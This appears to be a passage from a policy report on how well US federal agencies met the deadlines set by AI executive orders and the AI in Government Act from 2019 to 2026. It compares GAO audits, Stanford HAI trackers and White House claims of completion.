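| 10 August (180 days) | Agencies consider ways to improve the data that AI researchers want most | Not necessarily |
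| 10 August | Select Committee reports to the president on cloud computing | Not necessarily |
| 10 August | OMB issues a memorandum on regulating AI | Yes |
| 10 August | NIST issues a plan for AI technical standards | Yes |

Only four of the nine deadlines were likely to result in a public document. Two more deadlines depended on later events. Agencies with regulatory powers had 180 days after OMB's memorandum to submit their plans, and agencies that fund research had 90 days after each year's appropriations to identify the programs that would give priority to AI.

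Order 13960 covered the government's own use of AI. Each agency had to list its AI uses every year, and either bring each application into line with the order's principles or stop using it. OMB was to publish a roadmap of the guidance it planned to write. OPM had to list the programs that temporarily move federal staff between jobs, then report on how these programs could spread AI expertise.

The AI in Government Act gave OMB 270 days to issue guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI. It required OPM to create or update a job category for AI work and to forecast how many federal employees would hold such jobs in two and five years. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, had to set up an AI Center of Excellence.

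Trump signed Order 13960 48 days before he left office, and the act became law even later. Most of the work therefore fell to Biden's officials, who had not chosen the tasks or the dates.

### Two documents due on the same day

OMB's memorandum on regulating AI and NIST's standards plan were both due on Saturday 10 August 2019. NIST released its plan that month, so it was at most 21 days late. GAO's audit *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) judged that the Commerce Department had fully met the requirement for the plan.

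OMB issued its memorandum, M-21-06, on 17 November 2020, 645 days after Trump signed the order. The order had allowed 180 days, so the memorandum was 465 days late, or 463 if the weekend moved the deadline to Monday.

The order explains some of the difference, because Section 6(b) required OMB to release a draft for public comment before finishing the memorandum. NIST had no such requirement, although it did have to consult companies, universities and nonprofits. But even if OMB had given the public 60 days to comment and spent another 90 revising the draft, that would leave more than 300 days of the delay unexplained. The COVID-19 pandemic doesn't explain the first seven months of the delay either, because the United States didn't declare a national emergency until March 2020.

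OMB's job was also harder than NIST's, because more offices could object to OMB's memorandum and had more reason to. The order put NIST in charge of its plan, which covered how federal agencies should take part in writing technical standards, NIST's ordinary work. OMB had to coordinate with OSTP and the White House councils on domestic and economic policy, and to consult other agencies. Its memorandum had to tell the head of every agency how to approach AI in the industries that agency oversees.

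This is an inference from the text of the order, and OMB may have had other reasons. Still, the order gave OMB and NIST 180 days each, and a drafter who expected OMB to negotiate with several offices and publish a draft should have given it more time than NIST.

### How the delay reached the regulators

The regulators' plans were due 180 days after the date of OMB's memorandum, so OMB's delay also postponed their deadline. If OMB had finished on time, the plans would have been due on 6 February 2020, with almost a year left in Trump's term. They were instead due on 16 May 2021, four months into Biden's. The regulators missed no deadline in the meantime because their 180 days had not begun, so a count of missed deadlines would include OMB's late memorandum but not the 15-month delay it caused to the regulators' plans.

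The regulators also had trouble knowing whether the requirement applied to them. The Select Committee's co-chairs were responsible for deciding which agencies had to follow M-21-06, but GAO found that OSTP had not told agencies which ones those were. GAO recommended that OSTP send out a list. OSTP disagreed and had given GAO no update by July 2024. An agency that had never heard from OSTP could reasonably have assumed that it didn't have to write a plan.

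The departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, Interior and Transportation still had not finished this work when the audit came out in December 2023. Transportation sent OMB its plan in April 2024, almost three years late. The other three told the auditors they expected to finish in December 2024.

The order did not require agencies to publish the plans they submitted to OMB, so the Stanford researchers' public search could have missed plans sent only to OMB.

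### The guidance Congress asked for

The AI in Government Act required OMB to issue guidance by September 2021. This deadline should have been more binding than any in the two orders. Congress set it in a statute and named both the responsible office and the specific document, so it looks like a duty that a court could enforce under the *Norton* test.

When GAO published its audit more than two years later, OMB had still not issued the guidance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that agencies therefore could not write their required plans for following it.

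OMB issued a memorandum on agencies' use of AI in March 2024, about 30 months late. The memorandum did not include the template for agencies' plans that the act also requires, and the auditors were still waiting for it in May 2024. This task counts as late and only partly done under the categories used for Order 14409.

In October 2023 Biden gave OMB 150 days, until 28 March 2024, to issue guidance on the same subject. OMB issued the memorandum that March, two and a half years after Congress's deadline. The timing suggests that OMB, which is part of the president's own office, responds more to the president's wishes than to statutory deadlines. But public interest in AI had also grown greatly since 2021, so OMB might have moved faster in 2023 even without a new deadline.

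OPM made more progress on its tasks under the act, but it did not finish them either. By May 2024 it had estimated the number of AI jobs and prepared the forecast, but it had not created or updated the job category. Without a standard category, it is harder to tell which employees the estimates should include.

### What the auditors checked

GAO's 2023 audit covered more than deadlines. It compared what agencies had done with requirements from the executive orders, the act and OMB's guidance. It included the offices with government-wide duties and 23 of the 24 large agencies that must by law have a chief financial officer. GAO left out the Defense Department because it had recently reported on that department's AI work separately.

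Among the offices with government-wide duties, Commerce and GSA had fully met the requirements that GAO selected, while OMB, OPM and OSTP had not. Commerce had to write a standards plan and GSA had to open a center, tasks they could largely do themselves. The other three owed guidance, job categories or instructions that other agencies depended on, so their delays did more damage.

Of the 23 large agencies, 10 had met all the requirements specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. Excluding the exempt agency, 10 of 22 (45%) had met all their requirements. That figure doesn't show whether they met them on time, but according to a passage of the full audit quoted by Fox News, key efforts to improve the management of AI "have missed deadlines and are not yet completed".

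The 45% may also be too high. Energy, Labor, State, Veterans Affairs and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) received no recommendations except to fix their lists of AI uses, so the auditors seem to have counted all or most of them among the ten successful agencies, even though their lists had gaps.

### Inventories that existed but had gaps

Agencies can easily produce the lists, which the government calls AI use case inventories, but have trouble making them complete. For fiscal year 2022, 20 of the 23 agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, and the other three said they had none. NASA and Commerce reported the most. Agencies said they were already using AI in about 200 of these cases and were still planning most of the rest.

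All 20 agencies had an inventory, but GAO found comprehensive information in only five (25%). The other 15 inventories were incomplete or inaccurate in places. Some left out how far along a project was or whether its details could be made public. Two agencies had listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

These gaps limit what the inventories can be used for. Order 13960 directs agencies to correct or retire applications that don't meet its principles, which they can't do without knowing which systems they are running. An inventory that leaves out a project's stage doesn't show whether the system is already affecting people or is only an idea.

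Inventories are also hard to fix because agencies have to write a new one every year and OMB can change the instructions. After the audit, Transportation submitted an inventory based on the previous year's instructions, so it will need another update. The auditors found that the 2023 inventories from Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs both still lacked required information. State and Treasury said they would follow OMB's new guidance once it was final.

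Agencies also have a growing number of AI uses to report. At 11 agencies that GAO examined in a later study, reported uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Reported uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, rose from 32 to 282 over the same period.

Some agencies had no inventory to correct. The Small Business Administration published none from 2021 through 2024 and released its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. Yet the 2023 audit made no recommendations to the agency. It may have been one of the three agencies that reported no AI uses, though the audit's summary doesn't name them. The seven uses in its first inventory were all at an early stage, so the public probably missed little. But without a published inventory, outsiders could not tell whether an agency had no AI or had not reported it.

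### Four recommendations closed out of 35

The 2023 audit made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. GAO lists four as implemented and 31 as open, and its 2025 report gives the same total as of July 2025.

| What GAO recommended | Recommendations | Implemented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete and correct an agency's AI inventory | 15 | 0 |
| Plan to bring AI applications into line with Order 13960 or retire them | 10 | 0 |
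| Review powers over AI and send OMB a plan | 4 | 1 |
| Meet a government-wide duty of OMB, OSTP or OPM | 6 | 3 |

Four in 35 is 11%. The auditors made recommendations only where they found a problem, and the list leaves out requirements that agencies had already met, so 11% is not the share of all AI requirements met.

The four successes took less new work than one might expect from their number. OPM closed two of them in February 2024 with a single memorandum that listed the staff rotation programs and recommended ways to expand them. Transportation closed the third with its late plan.

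The fourth was OMB's public roadmap. OMB never had to write one, because the auditors accepted a list of OMB tasks and deadlines in Biden's Order 14110 as the roadmap. Biden's order came almost three years after Trump signed the order requiring the roadmap. Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended those tasks, but the recommendation still counted as implemented that July. The classification is defensible because the roadmap did exist for a time, but the list no longer showed OMB's current plans.

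In their replies, eight agencies set their own expected completion dates for 15 of the open recommendations. All the dates fell between September 2024 and January 2025, although USAID allowed for finishing later if its next inventory was late. By July 2025, the auditors had not accepted any of the 15 as complete.

Some of that work may have been finished without the auditors' approval, because they close a recommendation only after seeing evidence, and agencies don't always send it. The Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, said it had carried out both recommendations it received but provided no documents. The change of president probably slowed other agencies. OMB replaced its guidance on agencies' use of AI in April 2025, so a plan based on the 2024 version may have needed rewriting before anyone could approve it.

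Ten of the 19 agencies agreed with the auditors' recommendations, and most of the others agreed in part or took no position. The strongest objections came from the White House. OSTP rejected the only recommendation addressed to it, and OMB disputed the one about the roadmap, arguing that Biden's order had overtaken it.

In its 2025 report, GAO identified and described 94 current AI requirements with government-wide reach, but it did not test whether agencies had met them. OMB and OSTP officials declined to meet with the auditors for that review, though OSTP sent written comments.

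## How the deadlines of the 2023 Biden order were met

Agencies did far better with Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, than with the two AI orders before it. They finished most of the tasks that outsiders could check. One framework came out five months late, and a few other products were late or incomplete, even though the White House claimed that agencies met every deadline in the order's first year.

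### The size of the job

Researchers at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and two partner groups split the order into separate tasks and listed them in a public tracker, a spreadsheet with each task's due date and any evidence of delivery. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counts 150 requirements for more than 50 federal bodies, and 108 of the requirements (72%) have a deadline. The order's text sets 97 deadlines in days, some of which cover more than one task.

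Twenty-one of the tasks were due within 90 days and another 48 in the next 90. About 32 more were due by the end of the first year, 29 October 2024, which was a week before the presidential election. Only six or seven were due later.

The Executive Office of the President had 25 requirements, 12 of them for OMB's director, and the Commerce Department had 24, which together made up almost a third of the total. Another 13 applied to all agencies or to loosely defined groups, such as every agency that funds life-sciences research. Hiring AI specialists into government was the largest topic, with 21 requirements. Biden set deadlines for 90% of the requirements about AI safety, but for only half of those about workers and half of those about privacy.

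### What the White House reported

The White House published a fact sheet at each milestone. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), published on 29 January, covered the first 90 days. Agencies reported that they had completed every action due by then. Commerce had started requiring developers of the most powerful AI systems to report their safety test results, and nine agencies had assessed the risks of AI in critical infrastructure.

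On 29 April, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions 180 Days* (2024) listed all the 180-day actions as complete "on schedule". On 26 July, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) made the same claim for the 270-day actions and everything due earlier. Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) repeated the July claim as fact in its headline. On 30 October, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) announced that agencies had completed more than one hundred actions in the order's first year, each on schedule. That total is consistent with Stanford's count, which implies about 101 tasks with deadlines in the same period.

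Two of the fact sheets came out a day or two after their deadlines, on the next working day, because day 90 was a Sunday and day 180 was a Saturday. Several documents that agencies released on 29 April, including PCAST's report on AI in scientific research, count as on time under the weekend rule that courts use.

In April the White House claimed that every 180-day action was done, but its own description of one of them casts doubt on this. Biden had given the Defense Department 180 days to "complete" a pilot project that used AI to find flaws in government software, and the White House wrote that the department had "made progress on a pilot". The department reported its findings by 26 July, so it probably finished the pilot late.

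The Labor Department had the same 180 days to "develop and publish" principles for employers that use AI. The April fact sheet listed the principles as developed but didn't mention publication. By the end of May, the only public document the Stanford researchers had found was a set of answers for federal contractors, which left out the risk of job losses, a topic the order required. The department had released the principles by October.

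### What outsiders could confirm

The Stanford researchers marked a task "implemented" only if they found enough public evidence apart from the White House fact sheets. They marked it "in progress" if an agency had done part of the work or the task required continuing effort, and "not verifiably implemented" if they found no conclusive evidence.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) checked the 21 requirements that were due within 90 days and that the White House called complete. It confirmed that agencies had fully implemented 11 of them (52%). Another eight were in progress, and it found no independent evidence for the other two. Stanford reported a 90% success rate, which counts the eight in progress as successes.

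Neither figure exactly measures how many deadlines were met, because the 90% figure includes half-finished work and the 52% figure excludes some tasks that agencies had arguably done on time. For example, Commerce had 90 days to require reports from AI developers, and the Commerce Secretary announced in January that the department was using its powers to do so. The researchers marked this task "in progress", partly because Commerce would have to keep collecting the reports and partly because it had not disclosed which companies had to comply.

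At 180 days the public record looked better. According to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, the researchers confirmed 49 of the 69 requirements that had come due and that the White House called complete (71%). The tracker shows what kinds of task remained in doubt:

- Homeland Security had to publish a guide to US work options for foreign AI experts "in multiple relevant languages". In May, Stanford HAI found the guide clear and comprehensive but could find no way to switch languages.
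- The State Department had to "consider" new rules for certain exchange visitors. The White House reported that the department had evaluated the idea, and nobody outside could confirm it.
- The Labor Department had to send the president a report on helping workers displaced by AI. The White House reported that it had, but the researchers found no other sign of the report.

Only the first of these looks like a missed requirement. Officials could finish the State and Labor tasks in private, so they may well have met both deadlines.

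The researchers were sometimes generous too. They counted the Labor Department's answers for contractors as the required principles for employers, despite the missing topic, and a chapter in the annual Economic Report of the President as the required report on AI and the labor market. The true figure could therefore be lower than 71%.

### What the auditors found

GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) covered 13 requirements on managing AI in government and hiring people to work on it. GAO chose requirements that were due by the end of March 2024, affected the whole government and had clear deliverables. It judged all 13 fully implemented as of June 2024.

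GAO's dates show that agencies had not implemented all 13 by the March deadline, although FedScoop, a news site about federal technology, reported that they had. The General Services Administration had until 28 January 2024 to issue a framework for FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use. It issued it on 27 June, 151 days late. The delay mattered because the framework determines which AI tools, such as chat interfaces and coding assistants, get priority in the approval process.

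Eleven of the 13 requirements had a due date, which GAO lists by month. Agencies met nine of the 11 (82%) in or before the month they were due. This is a rough rate based on GAO's dates, as GAO did not calculate one. Of the other two, the FedRAMP framework was late, and GAO gives no clear completion date for the government's plans to recruit AI specialists.

Some of the nine successes were modest. The Technology Modernization Board had to "consider" prioritizing AI projects, and officials told GAO that it did so verbally at two meetings in November 2023. GAO also credited OMB with issuing the required instructions for agencies' AI inventories, which had no due date. OMB had issued them in early 2023, months before Biden signed the order. It released a draft update in March 2024 and expected to finish it by the end of the year.

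### Why the scores differ

| Scorekeeper | Tasks counted | Evidence | Cutoff | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House, one year | More than 100 | Agencies' reports | October 2024 | 100% complete and on schedule |
| Stanford HAI, 90 days | 21 | Public documents, statements and news reports | 8 February 2024 | 52% confirmed complete |
| Stanford HAI, 180 days | 69 | Same | 31 May 2024 | 71% confirmed complete |
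| GAO | 13 | Agency documents and interviews | June 2024 | 100% complete |

Much of the gap arises because the White House, GAO and Stanford accepted different kinds of evidence. The White House relied on what agencies told it, while GAO could also accept internal documents such as a meeting invitation. Stanford's figures are lower mostly because public evidence was missing or incomplete, which doesn't mean that agencies failed at the remaining tasks.

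GAO also chose requirements with clear deliverables, which are easier to finish, and to prove finished, than instructions to attract talent or streamline a process. None of the 13 requirements came from the sections on AI safety, workers or civil rights, so the fact that agencies completed all 13 doesn't show that they met the requirements in the rest of the order.

The results also depended on timing, because GAO and Stanford recorded whether agencies had finished by the date of the check. Only the White House claimed to measure whether they finished on time. The FedRAMP framework, for example, was five months late. In January the White House reported that agencies had completed every 90-day action, which should have included the framework, and in September GAO correctly counted it as complete, so neither result shows the delay. The White House may have been counting a draft or other early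 work, but the order told the agency to "develop and issue" the framework.

### Eight deliverables

| Deliverable | Due | Delivered | Days late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labor Department asks the public which occupations lack workers | 14 December 2023 | 15 December 2023 | 1 |
| Framework for prioritizing AI tools in FedRAMP | 28 January 2024 | 27 June 2024 | 151 |
| Patent office guidance on AI-assisted inventions | 27 February 2024 | 12 February 2024 | 0 (15 days early) |
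| OMB guidance on agencies' use of AI (M-24-10) | 28 March 2024 | 28 March 2024 | 0 |
| NIST profile on managing the risks of generative AI | 26 July 2024 | By 26 July 2024 | 0 |
| Commerce report on open-weight models | 26 July 2024 | Prepared by 26 July 2024; public by 30 October 2024 | Unclear |
| Agencies' security reviews of their data | 22 January 2025 at the latest | No public record of completion | Cancelled, or possibly overdue |
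| Four new national AI research institutes | 22 April 2025 | Two by October 2024 | Cancelled half done |

These examples include the most prominent documents and cases chosen because they had problems, so the share that were late can't be used to estimate how often work under the order was late overall.

OMB's guidance is the most impressive entry, because the office had missed a 2019 presidential deadline by 465 days and a congressional deadline by about 30 months. This time it issued a government-wide policy on the last permitted day. The policy covered all nine subjects that Biden had listed, from chief AI officers to minimum safeguards for systems that affect people's rights or safety.

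The order gave NIST 270 days to produce its profile, a companion to its general guide to AI risk. That was enough time to include public comment. NIST asked for input in December 2023, released a draft on 29 April 2024 and published the final version by the July deadline.

It is harder to tell whether the report on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, met its deadline. On the due date, the White House said that Commerce had "prepared" the report and would release it soon. The order required Commerce only to submit the report to the president, and the White House did not say when Biden received it.

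### Why agencies finished so much

The best-supported explanation is that agencies had started some of the work before the order existed. A web page for recruiting AI specialists went live in October 2023, the month the order was signed. The National Science Foundation had to fund at least one regional innovation program with a focus on AI, and met this requirement two months early by announcing ten programs on many subjects. The Energy Department had 180 days to set up an office for AI and other emerging technologies and announced one after six weeks. Homeland Security only had to "continue" writing a rule on skilled-worker visas.

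Stanford HAI suggested in November 2023 that the short deadlines might reflect work already under way. If so, the completion rate overstates how much the deadlines achieved, because agencies would have finished some of the work anyway. The examples don't show how much, but NIST's profile and Treasury's report on AI and cybersecurity in banking appear to be mostly new work, and both came out on time.

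The order was also easier to follow than its predecessors because, according to Stanford HAI, it defined tasks, responsible officials and timelines much more clearly. The same researchers had found that, under the earlier orders, agencies completed tasks with deadlines at a considerably higher rate than tasks without them, or at least that outsiders could confirm that a higher share were completed. Research on executive orders in general also links specific instructions to higher compliance. But the deadlines may not be the cause, since drafters may set them mainly for tasks that are easy to define and finish.

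The White House AI Council, which the order created to coordinate agencies, probably helped them meet the deadlines. White House officials told GAO it had met about every four to six weeks. Deputy Chief of Staff Bruce Reed convened it on 29 January 2024, the first working day after the 90-day deadline, so agencies knew a senior official would ask about their work. A separate task force on hiring met weekly at first and monthly from February.

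No study has tested the council's effect, and its minutes are not public. The FedRAMP framework was five months late even though the council met regularly. OMB's turnaround suggests that White House attention matters, but OMB also had more reason to act by 2023, because ChatGPT had made AI a political issue and GAO was preparing to report that the guidance Congress wanted was overdue.

New hiring explains less, at least for the early deadlines. The government had hired more than 150 people for AI-related jobs by late April 2024, more than 200 by July and more than 250 by October. But 69 of the 108 dated tasks were due by the end of April, and a person hired in March could have contributed little to a report due a few weeks later. The new staff were also spread thinly across the government, and some worked on things like permits rather than the order's deliverables. Homeland Security planned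 an AI corps of 50 and had brought on just over 30 by October.

Hiring may have contributed more to the later tasks, but agencies still relied heavily on people they already had. Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) studied the chief AI officers whom agencies appointed under OMB's guidance and found that only one agency had brought in someone from outside government. According to FedScoop, the study also found agencies' budget requests for AI insufficient.

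The Stanford researchers favor public tracking of agencies' progress as the explanation. After their critical 2022 study of the earlier orders, Congress held hearings and asked agencies for regular updates, and the researchers then saw more agencies meet the old requirements. Under Biden's order, the White House published tables of completed actions with their deadlines, and NIST listed its own tasks and due dates on a web page.

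This account is plausible, but the researchers were assessing the effect of their own work. Publicity may also lead agencies to announce more of the tasks they complete, for example in press releases, without completing more. That could make them look much better in Stanford's tracker. The rise from 52% to 71% between the two checks doesn't show which explanation is right, because the second check included many new tasks and gave agencies more time on the old ones.

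OMB's guidance required every large agency to post a plan for complying with it, and these plans provide better evidence. Stanford RegLab found that 19 of the 24 largest agencies (79%) posted theirs by the deadline. It called this a significant improvement over earlier assessments, though the plans varied greatly in detail. The rate is close to the 82% calculated from GAO's dates for a different set of tasks, and both are well above the 47% for statutory rulemaking deadlines, though rules are harder to produce.

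The election gave Biden's officials another reason to hurry. Axios observed in July 2024 that a new Trump administration would find the order harder to undo if agencies had already completed most of its tasks. About 94% of the tasks with deadlines were due before the election.

### What the revocation cancelled

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it. By then, all but a handful of its dated tasks had come due.

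The National Science Foundation (NSF) had established two of the four AI research institutes the order required by October 2024. It already funded 25 such institutes and could add more without the order, but once the order was revoked, it no longer had a presidential deadline to do so.

OMB's deadline for guidance on labeling the government's own digital content depended on when earlier steps were completed. If they had all been on time, OMB would have had until June 2025 at the latest. Outsiders can't calculate the exact due date because the White House reported only that Commerce had submitted the first report in the sequence by 26 July 2024.

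The order required agencies to review whether their public data could help someone build weapons such as biological or nuclear ones. The reviews were due 180 days after officials completed a set of guidelines, which were due on 26 July 2024. If officials finished the guidelines that day, the reviews were due on 22 January 2025, but Trump revoked the order two days earlier, which cancelled any unfinished reviews before their deadline. If they finished the guidelines on 23 July, the reviews were due on 19 January, and any agency that had not completed its review by then missed the deadline.

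None of the three assessments covers the few tasks that came due between the White House's last fact sheet and the order's revocation. The Stanford researchers had last updated theirs in June, and GAO had looked only at tasks due by March. For example, Biden's national security adviser and OMB's director had until 22 December 2024 to coordinate steps toward making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, but the outcome is unknown.

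The revocation had a larger effect on duties that recur or have no end date. Agencies had to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure at least once a year. The first assessments were due on 28 January 2024, so the second would have been due about a week after Trump revoked the order. These duties barely affect an on-time rate, because most have no single deadline.

Some duties outlasted the order because they did not depend on it alone. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 also provides for the annual inventories of agencies' AI uses, so OMB still had to issue instructions for them. OMB's guidance on agencies' use of AI also remained in effect for about three months after the order ended.

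## How the AI directives signed since January 2025 have fared

Trump signed the first AI order of his new term on 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's AI order. Outsiders can tell what happened to only a few of the deadlines he has set since. Excluding Order 14409, six tasks have outcomes clear enough to count. Officials completed three, one of them definitely on time. The Commerce Department still had not published the two documents it owed more than six weeks after they were due, and the FTC produced only a proposal, 112 days late. Four of the six tasks come from one unusually contentious order, so they are a poor guide to the administration's overall record.

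As before, "not checked" means that nobody searched for evidence on the task.

| Directive | Task | Due | Delivered | Days late | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EO 14179 | OMB revises two memoranda on agencies' AI | 24 March 2025 | April 2025 | 8 to 37 | GAO, which gives only the month |
| EO 14179 | White House advisers write an AI action plan | 22 July 2025 | July 2025 | 0 to 9 | GAO, which gives only the month |
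| EO 14277 | Education task force plans a national AI competition | 22 July 2025 | Date unknown | Unknown | The competition has a page on the administration's AI website |
| EO 14277 | Education task force identifies federal AI resources for schools | 22 July 2025 | Not checked | Unknown | None |
| EO 14319 | OMB issues guidance on buying "unbiased" AI | 20 November 2025 | Not checked | Unknown | None |
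| EO 14363 | Seven Genesis Mission tasks | 23 January to 24 November 2026 | Not checked | Unknown | None |
| EO 14365 | Attorney General establishes the AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 | 0 (1 day early) | Two law firms give the date |
| EO 14365 | Commerce publishes a list of burdensome state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Not by 24 April 2026 | At least 44 | News report; no later sign of the list |
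| EO 14365 | Commerce issues a notice on broadband funding | 11 March 2026 | Not by 24 April 2026 | At least 44 | News report |
| EO 14365 | FTC issues a policy statement | 11 March 2026 | Proposal on 1 July 2026 | 112 for the proposal | The FTC's own announcement |
| EO 14365 | FCC opens a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | Disputed | Not in the weeks after 11 March 2026 | Possibly none | A law firm's review |
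| NSPM-11 | Secretary of War updates the autonomous weapons directive | 3 September 2026 | No update found | Unknown | Three searches |
| NSPM-11 | Three other 90-day tasks | 3 September 2026 | Not checked | Unknown | None |
| NSPM-11 | Seven 120-day tasks | 3 October 2026 | Not checked | Unknown | None |

The administration's list, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, also includes orders on federal procurement (April 2025) and childhood cancer (September 2025). The table omits both because nobody checked their deadlines. It omits the September 2026 order on the term "super intelligence" and two July 2025 orders on data centers and AI exports for the same reason.

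### The memoranda and the action plan

Order 14179 set two deadlines, and officials met or narrowly missed both. OMB had until 24 March 2025 to revise two Biden-era memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. According to GAO, it issued both replacements in April, so they were one to five weeks late. The delay was small compared with that of OMB's 2020 memorandum on regulating AI, but OMB also had less to do this time because it was revising existing documents.

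The administration's AI website lists a fact sheet on "Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement", apparently about the new memoranda, under 23 January 2025, the day Trump signed the order. The fact sheet's web address places it in April, so anyone relying on the listed date could mistakenly conclude that OMB finished the work the day the order was signed.

The action plan was due on 22 July 2025. GAO dates the plan to that month but doesn't give a day. If the White House released it with the three AI orders that Trump signed on 23 July, it was one day late. A delay that short hardly matters for a government-wide plan, but a strict on-time rate would count it as a miss.

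### Activity without delivery dates

For several other orders, there is good evidence that officials did something but not that they did it by the deadline.

The AI Education Task Force had two tasks due on 22 July 2025, the same date as the action plan. One was to plan the Presidential AI Challenge. The challenge now has a page on the administration's website, so the task force must have planned it at some point, but the page's existence doesn't show whether the plan was ready within 90 days. The deadline for teaching materials is even harder to score because it depends on when the task force first announced a partnership.

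OMB's guidance on "unbiased" AI had a firmer deadline. Order 14319 bars agencies from buying AI models that put ideological agendas ahead of truthfulness and accuracy, and it gave OMB 120 days, until 20 November 2025, to explain how agencies should apply this. GAO listed the guidance as forthcoming in September 2025, two months before it was due, so its review doesn't show whether OMB met the deadline. The date also matters to agencies, which have to make sure that their contracts for large language models follow the order's principles. Contracting officers would want the guidance before they wrote the clauses.

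The other two July orders have produced visible results. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that two data-center projects, in Richmond and in Ohio, gained access to FAST-41, a federal process for coordinating permits. The Energy Department also chose four federal sites for a first round of data centers. It had already identified 16 candidates in April 2025, three months before Trump signed the order. Under the export order, the Commerce Department set up a program to promote American AI abroad and received 78 applications. By 27 August 2026 it had not publicly named any export packages it would support.

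The Genesis Mission held its first official meeting on 18 December 2025, only 24 days after Trump signed the order, according to Long (2025) in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*. Representatives of 24 companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, met the Energy Secretary and OSTP's director and signed memoranda of understanding with the administration. These agreements may have helped the secretary identify computing resources, which he had to do by February, but they don't complete any of the order's seven dated tasks. The mission was still running in June 2026, when Trump assigned it national security work in NSPM-11.

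### The order against state AI laws

Of the AI directives signed in this period, Order 14365 has the best-documented deadlines and the worst known record of meeting them. Trump signed it on 11 December 2025, shortly after remarks that began at 6:05 p.m. (Office of the Federal Register, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework*, 2025). Its 30-day deadline therefore fell on Saturday 10 January 2026 and its 90-day deadline on Wednesday 11 March.

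The Attorney General established the AI Litigation Task Force by memorandum on 9 January, according to the law firm Proskauer's *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers* (2026). Another firm's guide, Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, gives the same date. The deadline was easy to meet because the Attorney General needed only to sign a document and assign lawyers.

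Accounts differ on whether the Justice Department has since taken a state to court. Proskauer knew of no lawsuit by the task force when it wrote its review, some time after 20 March. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the department joined a federal lawsuit over Colorado's AI law on 24 April. But an Associated Press story published by ABC News in June, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), found no indication from the White House that it had gone to court against a state's AI law. PPC Land is probably right, because it gives the type of filing and the day. The Associated Press may have meant only lawsuits that the administration started itself. The disagreement doesn't affect the score, because the order set a deadline only for creating the task force.

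The Commerce Secretary had until 11 March to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws and those the task force should challenge. At a minimum, the evaluation had to cover laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that may violate the Constitution. By the same date, the secretary had to issue a notice on the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which funds internet infrastructure. States with laws the evaluation identified were to lose access to some of the program's remaining money, as far as federal law allows.

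Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that neither document had appeared, and the department did not respond to Axios' questions. A search found no later news of the list, so it is unclear whether Commerce dropped the evaluation, is still working on it or finished it privately. A private version would not meet the deadline, because the order required the secretary to publish the evaluation.

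The missing list delays other work. The broadband notice has to refer to it, and Baker Botts describes the order as a sequence in which Commerce identifies laws before the task force challenges them. But Trump named Colorado's law in the order itself, so the Justice Department could act against that one without waiting for Commerce's list.

Sources disagree about the FCC's deadline for opening its proceeding. Proskauer says the deadline was 11 March and the FCC missed it. Axios says the FCC has 90 days from the date Commerce identifies the state laws, which would have given it until 9 June had Commerce published on time. Axios's version makes more sense, since the FCC would want to know which state laws a federal standard might override. If Axios is right, the 90 days have not started, and Commerce's delay has kept the FCC from missing a deadline, much as OMB's late memorandum did for the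 regulators in 2020.

An FTC spokesman told Axios on 24 April that the commission's policy statement would "come out very soon". The FTC released a proposed statement 68 days later, on 1 July (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*), with public comments due by 31 July (FTC, 2026). One search found no final version.

Under the proposal, a company may be deceiving its users if it secretly steers an AI system toward ideological goals they did not ask for. Ordinary errors caused by the limits of the technology don't count as deception. The FTC argues that federal law would override a state law that forced a company to deceive people in this way, because a state cannot require what federal law forbids.

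It is debatable whether the proposal satisfies the order. Moriarty writes that it does. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that the proposal carries out the president's directive, but treats its adoption as still to come. The FTC's chairman said the comments would help the commission "formulate a final policy". The fairest description of the directive is "partly done", because companies can already see how the FTC intends to read the law, but the commission has not adopted the policy statement the order asked for. OMB's 2020 memorandum likewise counted as delivered only once it was final.

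The delay may have had one benefit, because Colorado revised its AI law between Trump's signing and the proposal, and the FTC was able to address the new version. A statement issued in March might have needed updating within months.

The two White House advisers who had to recommend a federal AI law had no deadline. They published their recommendation on 20 March 2026, 99 days after the signing, while three tasks due nine days earlier were still unfinished. This is the opposite of what the Stanford researchers found for the 2019 and 2020 orders. The recommendation was probably easier to complete. It is four pages long, and Axios called it more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. It also has no legal effect unless Congress acts, so nobody could challenge it in court.

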